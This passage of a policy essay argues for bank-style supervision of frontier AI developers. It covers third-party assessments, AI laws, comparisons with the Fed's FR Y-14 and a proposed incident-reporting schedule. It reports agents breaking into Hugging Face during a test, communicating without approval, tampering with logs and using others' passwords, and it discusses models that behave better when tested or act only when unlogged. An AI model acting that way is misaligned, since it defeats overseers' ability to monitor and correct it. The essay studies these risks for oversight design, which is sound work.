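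OpenAI withheld less from publication than Anthropic did. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators were limited more by scope and time. Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI had defined July 7 to 13 as the period of the incident, so the company's choice of dates shaped what the investigators looked at. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages. They would have had to read a sample or search with software, and either method can miss important messages.

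### The UK's test with safeguards off

The AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and it cautions in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on, as in public use.

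GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three, broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time. The results are much weaker evidence about real companies, because the institute tested one network, nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Further runs could separate these effects. For example, if the model succeeded in all 12 attempts without defenders but only 4 of 12 with them, a company would know how much its security staff could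 help.

The test also could not measure how well OpenAI's safeguards work. To find out, the institute would need to repeat the test with the safeguards on and let experts try to defeat them. It would also need OpenAI's logs to learn how many customers had tried to use the public version in this way.

Even so, the result was useful to people who must prepare for attacks. A criminal who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and other developers may soon have equally capable models. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organizations should reassess their resilience now.

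### The terms of voluntary access

METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses. Donations fund its work, although several of those companies give it free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do its most informative work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that this influenced the assessment's design. METR let companies drop out without any public notice, which it called a silent exit. A bank cannot leave the Fed's stress test in this way. With a silent exit, readers cannot tell whether a company is missing because it never took part or because it disliked what the assessors were finding.

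The terms differ widely even at a single company:

- For Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.
- For an October review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, METR saw only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that it made no redactions and that they had not changed their conclusions.
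- For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended on what was missing.

The third arrangement is the best of these for readers, despite the large redactions, because it shows them where evidence is missing. An assessor can protect readers further by reading both the full and redacted texts and judging whether the cuts make the public version misleading. METR received both texts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

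Assessors have since gained deeper access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, though it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, responded that assessors' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Repeatability is a weakness of all this work, because nobody else can redo an analysis when only six people may see the data.

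Companies legitimately worry that each outside assessor is another possible source of leaks. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). Even so, earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

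### What the law requires

A government can require a developer to give information to an authority, to publish it, or both. An authority with access to the evidence can check the developer's claims even if the public never sees that evidence. Everyone can read what a developer is required to publish, but the developer writes the document, and possibly no one else can check it.

| Measure | What authorities or auditors get | What the developer must publish | Status in early December 2026 |
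|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, other information and access to the model | A summary of the training data | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each new model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | A safety framework | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
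| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | A safety framework | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| White House accord | Audits by outside firms | No legal duty | Voluntary; companies are to hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The EU has the strongest power to demand access. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documents the act makes it keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a query interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses can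 be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use these powers to ask for a private risk report like the one METR read, but it would have to protect trade secrets and has no general duty to publish what it finds. Its reach inside a company is also uncertain. The act exempts research and testing on models before their release, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which agents broke out. The question may soon matter. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

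The California and New York laws rely mainly on published documents and incident reports, and neither gives the state a power like the EU's to test a model. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which covers some of the activity that METR studied at Anthropic. A developer may redact trade secrets from the documents it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York placed its new AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks.

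An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, which adds a check on the developers' own accounts. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. What the auditors can learn will depend on their access. An auditor who compares a company's published policy with its internal procedures may find that it skipped a required test. To judge whether a test was any good, the auditor would need to see the results and perhaps run the model.

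Outside auditors may arrive sooner under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

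Members of Congress have proposed going further. On December 4, the news site Transformer described three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as METR's staff now work at Anthropic, but the companies could not simply ask them to leave. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

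## Whether AI regulators need a counterpart to the FR Y-14

Several writers on AI policy have drawn on bank supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should oversee the most advanced AI companies much as they oversee banks, with broad powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) adapts the Fed's stress tests and Basel III, the international capital standard for banks, to AI. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper for Microsoft, Judge writes that in a stress test the regulator usually provides the scenario and runs its own model, while the bank provides the data.

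To copy the Federal Reserve's approach, an AI regulator would need detailed records from developers and its own method for estimating risk from them. It could start collecting useful records soon, but nobody yet knows how to reliably estimate risk from them.

### Logs resemble loan records, but weights do not

The Fed uses loan records as inputs to its own model. The closest AI equivalents are logs, incident records and test transcripts, because they document what a system did and under what conditions, whereas the weights are the system being tested.

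A regulator with a model's weights can test whether the model breaks into a simulated company network. Bank supervisors can't put a bank through a recession to see what happens, so the Fed has to estimate the result from loan records. But an AI regulator would still need the developer's records, because the weights don't show how many agents the developer runs, what permissions they have or whether anyone notices when they misbehave.

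Suppose a developer's agents carry out 40 million tasks in a quarter, and in 3 of every million, an agent tries to do something it has no permission to do. If the developer's monitoring stops 95 percent of those 120 attempts, 6 succeed. Good logs could supply all of these figures, much as loan records help the Fed estimate defaults. The regulator would still have to estimate the harm from those 6 actions, which could be anything from a deleted test file to a break-in at a hospital. AI regulators have no records of past harm comparable to lenders' long records of what they recovered from defaulted loans.

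### How the two fields compare

| Item | FR Y-14 | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | A loan, card account, security or trading position | None agreed; it could be an agent's run, an incident or a test attempt |
| Definitions | Written instructions for each field | Legal definitions of a serious incident, which can be narrow |
| Size threshold | $100 billion in assets, then a materiality threshold for many schedules | Often the computing power used to train a model |
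| Attestation | A senior officer signs at the largest firms | Voluntary assurances to an assessor |
| Missing data | The Fed usually substitutes an unfavorable value | No general rule |
| Supervisor's own model | The same equations for every bank | Proposed indexes that nobody has tested |

AI incidents are harder to count than loans. OpenAI could have counted the July break-in at Hugging Face as one incident, as the about 700 agents that took part, or as the about 1,200 that communicated without approval. If one company counted incidents and another counted agents, the first could look hundreds of times safer even if both had the same problem.

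The definitions also leave gaps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that California's SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. By contrast, a bank has to report when a borrower stops paying, whatever its reason for making the loan.

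A size threshold is easier to apply to banks than to AI companies because banks' assets appear in their accounts, while computing power is harder for outsiders to check. Computing power also becomes a worse guide as training gets more efficient, because a company can build an equally capable model with less of it. The Federal Reserve can ask banks below its threshold for extra data when necessary. An AI regulator would need the same authority, since a small company might build a dangerous model.

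Even that power would not give a regulator logs of every model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), outsiders can inspect a model with published weights in ways they cannot inspect a closed one, and much of the oversight happens on the platforms that host the files. But once someone downloads the weights and runs them on a private computer, neither the developer nor the platform has a log of what the model does.

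The closest parallel to attestation is a checklist that METR asked Anthropic to complete during a 2025 review, confirming the assumptions that mattered most to METR's assessment. METR could not publish the answers. The Fed's rules require the largest banks to attest to their data, whereas METR had no legal power to demand a reply.

The Fed fills gaps in a bank's data with high or low values from other banks, such as the 90th percentile. This would not work well for AI, because with only six companies filing, the 90th percentile would be close to the worst company's figure. An AI regulator could instead treat every agent run without a complete log as unmonitored.

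The supervisor's own model is the largest gap. Mehta proposes an index of how much damage a model could do if it pursued the wrong goals:

*effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system so far. For example, two models might have the same training compute and an autonomy score of 0.8. The first is widely used and has a reach of 0.5, so its index is 0.4 times its training compute. The second runs in an isolated laboratory and has a reach of 0.05, so its index is 0.04 times its training compute. The Fed can compare its projected default rates with actual defaults, but nobody has shown that the first model is ten times as dangerous as the second.

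Developers would also have a reason to choose low scores. Mehta proposes publishing a standardized score next to each developer's own. He compares this with a Basel rule that limits how much banks gain from their internal models. If the standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own models can't reduce the figure below $72.5 billion.

Even a working index should not be the regulator's only estimate. Til Schuermann, an early architect of the Fed's stress tests, argued in *US Fed urged to curb reliance on its own stress-test models* that the Fed should also use banks' internal projections. Recommendations from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) likewise call for banks and supervisors to build their own sets of models. An AI regulator has more reason than the Fed to compare its estimates with developers' estimates, because its own would start with almost no record of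 success.

### Standing access to weights and logs

Some assessors argue that testing a finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, where the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It argues that a model can be dangerous inside the company long before release, and that the risk depends on the company's controls as well as the model. Apollo has taken steps to become such an evaluator, so it would benefit if the idea were adopted, but the Hugging Face case supports its point.

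GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The first assessments would cover how companies monitor their agents, what they let the agents do and how well the models follow their intended goals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) bases its definition of an audit on "deep, secure access to non-public information". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

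Some experimental evidence supports access to weights. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

The heads of several AI companies have called for embedded evaluators. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets conditions including that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Embedded evaluators could discover problems that the designers of a form did not anticipate. But if six teams study six companies in different ways, a regulator may struggle to compare their reports. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem with the FR Y-14 by collecting the same fields from every bank.

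### Structured access for specific questions

Alternatively, a regulator's access could depend on what it wants to know. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access different audits need. They trained neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of a model's internal workings it could see.

| Audit task | What helped most |
|---|---|
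| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detecting a developer that passes off one response as another | Access to the model's internal layers, especially the early ones |
| Detecting a language model's lies | Access to one internal layer, with modest help from more queries and a larger auditor |

A regulator investigating discrimination might therefore learn more from extra queries than from the weights, while one that suspects a developer of faking responses would need to inspect the model's internals. Regulators and developers could also use the results to negotiate, since a developer that won't open its model could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. But the first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the amounts may not hold for the largest systems.

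*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that independent tests will require structured access "and perhaps the weights themselves". It also suggests testing models during training, which would be consistent with Apollo's point about timing.

This approach works less well when the regulator doesn't know what to ask. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved. A supervisor who regularly receives records might notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

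### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

Developers have a strong argument against giving regulators copies of their weights, because anyone who steals a copy has the whole model. Stealing a bank's mortgage records can harm the borrowers but doesn't give the thief what he would need to run the bank. Suppose each copy of the weights has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, independent of the others. If a developer keeps one copy and gives five regulators one each, the chance that someone steals at least one rises from 2 to about 11 percent.

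Internal logs may show competitors which research ideas are working, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment. Customers' logs are more private than most FR Y-14 records. The Fed knows what each FR Y-14 field will contain, such as a credit score, but a conversation with a chatbot may contain someone's medical history or a company's unreleased accounts. Even the ability to query a model carries risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

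Companies may also distrust the government that receives the data. Mehta warns that a regulator could use safety reports for surveillance, demand secret ways into a system or punish companies that fall out of political favor. According to Lawfare, after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable the model. The government lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. A company that has been through this could reasonably ask for legal limits on how officials use its reports.

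Mehta would leave weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports, legally restrict how the reports are used, and let the system expire unless legislators renew it. The Lawfare article considers an industry body modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under government supervision. Such a body could keep some records from officials, but the companies would help oversee themselves.

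The objections are convincing against sending regulators copies of model weights or customers' full conversations, but much weaker against counting incidents or having inspectors read logs and test models on the developer's own computers.

### Whether reporting is premature

A regulator might collect thousands of fields without learning how dangerous any model is. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. AI may be harder to define, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

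Mehta acknowledges that the ratios and tiers he proposes might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. The public could then believe that someone had measured the danger when nobody had. The paperwork could also favor large companies, which can more easily afford it.

Wills draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He argues that governments should gather information and build expertise before imposing rigid rules, because many of the most serious risks are still speculative. The Fed's history partly supports him, since the Fed began collecting FR Y-14 data before it could estimate every bank's results independently. But the Fed already knew what counted as a default and had decades of defaults to study.

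Evidence from US lending suggests that supervision can lead companies to measure risks even when they disagree about methods. *(Un)supervised*, an essay about research that Emily Black presented in 2026, describes how banks test their lending models for discrimination. Every institution in the study that was subject to fair-lending supervision had a team for this testing, while organizations without such supervision largely did not. Staff attributed this more to examiners, who could visit and ask for proof, than to the threat of lawsuits.

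The same staff described a lot of defensive paperwork. Some institutions mainly wanted to show an examiner that they had looked for a fairer model, and executives could still keep the one they had. Teams also kept using methods that regulators had accepted, even when newer evidence suggested those methods didn't work. The research relied on interviews and could not show what would have happened without supervision.

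These findings support collecting a small number of facts about AI systems now, but not using an unvalidated score to set a penalty or decide whether a model may be released.

### Severe AI harms are rare

The Fed can fit a model of credit card defaults to millions of accounts because customers default regularly. An AI regulator hopes to have no catastrophes from which to estimate risk. If ten companies ran advanced models for five years without a catastrophe, the data would be consistent with an annual risk of almost 6 percent per company, and with one of 0.01 percent. More detailed records of those years would not be enough to show which figure was closer to the true risk.

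The best reply is to study smaller, more common events that come before serious ones, as the Fed will do with covenant breaches. An AI regulator could count attempts to leave a test environment, tamper with logs or use someone else's password. It could then check whether companies with more blocked attempts later had more successful ones. Estimating how likely a successful attempt is to lead to a catastrophe would still require judgment.

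Combined records could also reveal a weakness that several companies share. In Mehta's example, the same jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, works on two companies' models. Each company might treat it as an isolated fault, much as eight banks might not notice that their borrowers have the same owner.

### A model may recognize a test

Unlike a loan, whose risk doesn't change when an examiner looks at it, an AI model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Apollo names this as one reason to look beyond pre-release tests. If a model breaks a rule once in 10,000 test tasks but 8 times in 10,000 ordinary ones, a regulator that sees only the tests will underestimate the rate of violations by a factor of eight.

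Logs of ordinary work can reveal that gap. The regulator could wait until the quarter ended to choose which runs to inspect, as the Fed's 2011 design did with the date for reporting trading positions. Neither the company nor the model would then know the selection in advance. This would not catch a model that behaved well whenever it was logged and waited for a chance to act without a log, so inspectors would also have to check whether any activity was missing from the logs.

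Access to a model's internal workings may help, but it is not yet a dependable way to detect lies. When Goyal and colleagues tested their auditors on kinds of lies absent from the training data, more access to the model did not always improve the results.

### Models change faster than forms

The latest FR Y-14 revision took two and a half years. If a reporting form for AI took as long to revise, regulators could be collecting data on systems that developers had already replaced.

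Mehta proposes a review at least once a year and a faster procedure for emergencies. A regulator could also choose fields that describe actions instead of technical designs. For example, a field for whether an agent used a password without permission will still make sense after the next model comes out. For anything new, the regulator could send a one-off request and add a permanent field only if the answers proved useful.

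### Staff, computing power and the will to act

The Institute for Security and Technology comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff and equipment to finish on time.

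In 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Similar teams for six AI developers would need 90 to 120 people, and the companies pay far more than a regulator does for many of these people's skills. Wills thinks public service and real decision-making authority could attract some of them. The regulator could also charge developers fees, as bank supervisors do, and use software to read most of the logs. If that software relied on a model made by the company being inspected, the regulator would need to test it on logs that people had already checked.

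A regulator also has to act on what it finds. Judge notes that the 2009 bank stress tests could be rigorous partly because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, some of which could rescue a bank that failed. Without such a backstop, regulators may hesitate to publish bad news. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent, because a central bank cannot stop a dangerous system from spreading by lending money.

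Even strong legal powers may go unused. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that the Swiss regulator FINMA expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how it would respond to a bad result. Mehta suggests steps such as isolating a model from networks, limiting its tools or slowing its deployment, which a regulator could take without first being certain of a catastrophe.

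### What one quarterly schedule could contain

The schedule below is the author's own illustration. It covers agents that a developer runs internally, including during training and tests, because outsiders see little of this activity. The developer would file one record for each run in which an agent tried to do something outside its permissions.

| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Run and incident | A number for the run and another for the incident it belongs to |
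| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights |
| Purpose | Training, test or internal work |
| Action attempted | Entered an outside system, used another user's password, altered a log |
| Result | Blocked, completed or unknown |
| Discovery | Monitoring software, employee or outsider, and hours until found |
| State of the log | Complete, partial or missing |

It would also report the total number of runs and the share it monitored. Separate numbers for runs and incidents would let the regulator see that 700 agents had taken part in one break-in. The schedule would contain no weights or customer conversations. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, identifies the file without revealing its contents.

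A developer would file if it trained models using more than a set amount of computing power and ran agents more than a million times a quarter. The regulator could still ask smaller companies for the same data. A senior officer would sign each filing, and there would be penalties for knowingly false entries but not for honest readings of unclear instructions.

To make false entries easier to catch, the company would keep its logs but send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's logs. If anyone later changed a log, the fingerprint would no longer match. Because an agent might write a false entry before the company took the fingerprint, inspectors would also compare the logs with network records that the agents couldn't edit. They would check the total number of runs against the company's computing bills.

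Inspectors would also read a random sample of runs that the company had not reported. Suppose it reported 120 events among 4 million runs but left out another 1,080. A sample of 10,000 would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the company had left out only 100, the chance would fall to 22 percent. Inspectors would need to check about 92,000 runs to raise the chance to 90 percent, so software would have to read them first.

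If each filing took as long as an average FR Y-14Q and cost $150 an hour, a company would spend about $1.1 million a year. A two-year pilot could test whether the records were worth that, and it could start by agreement. *Who Can Say No?* describes a precedent in US banking, where New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house inspect them and expel any that failed inspection, and the law took over that role only later.

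The most useful evidence would be a finding that blocked attempts in one quarter predicted successful ones in the next. Six companies would provide only 48 quarterly filings in two years, so the regulator would also have to compare model versions and teams within each company. The schedule would also prove its value if inspectors found serious incidents that a developer had missed, or if a warning based on one company's records led another to fix the same weakness. If the records had predicted nothing and changed no decision by the end of the pilot, the regulator should stop collecting them.
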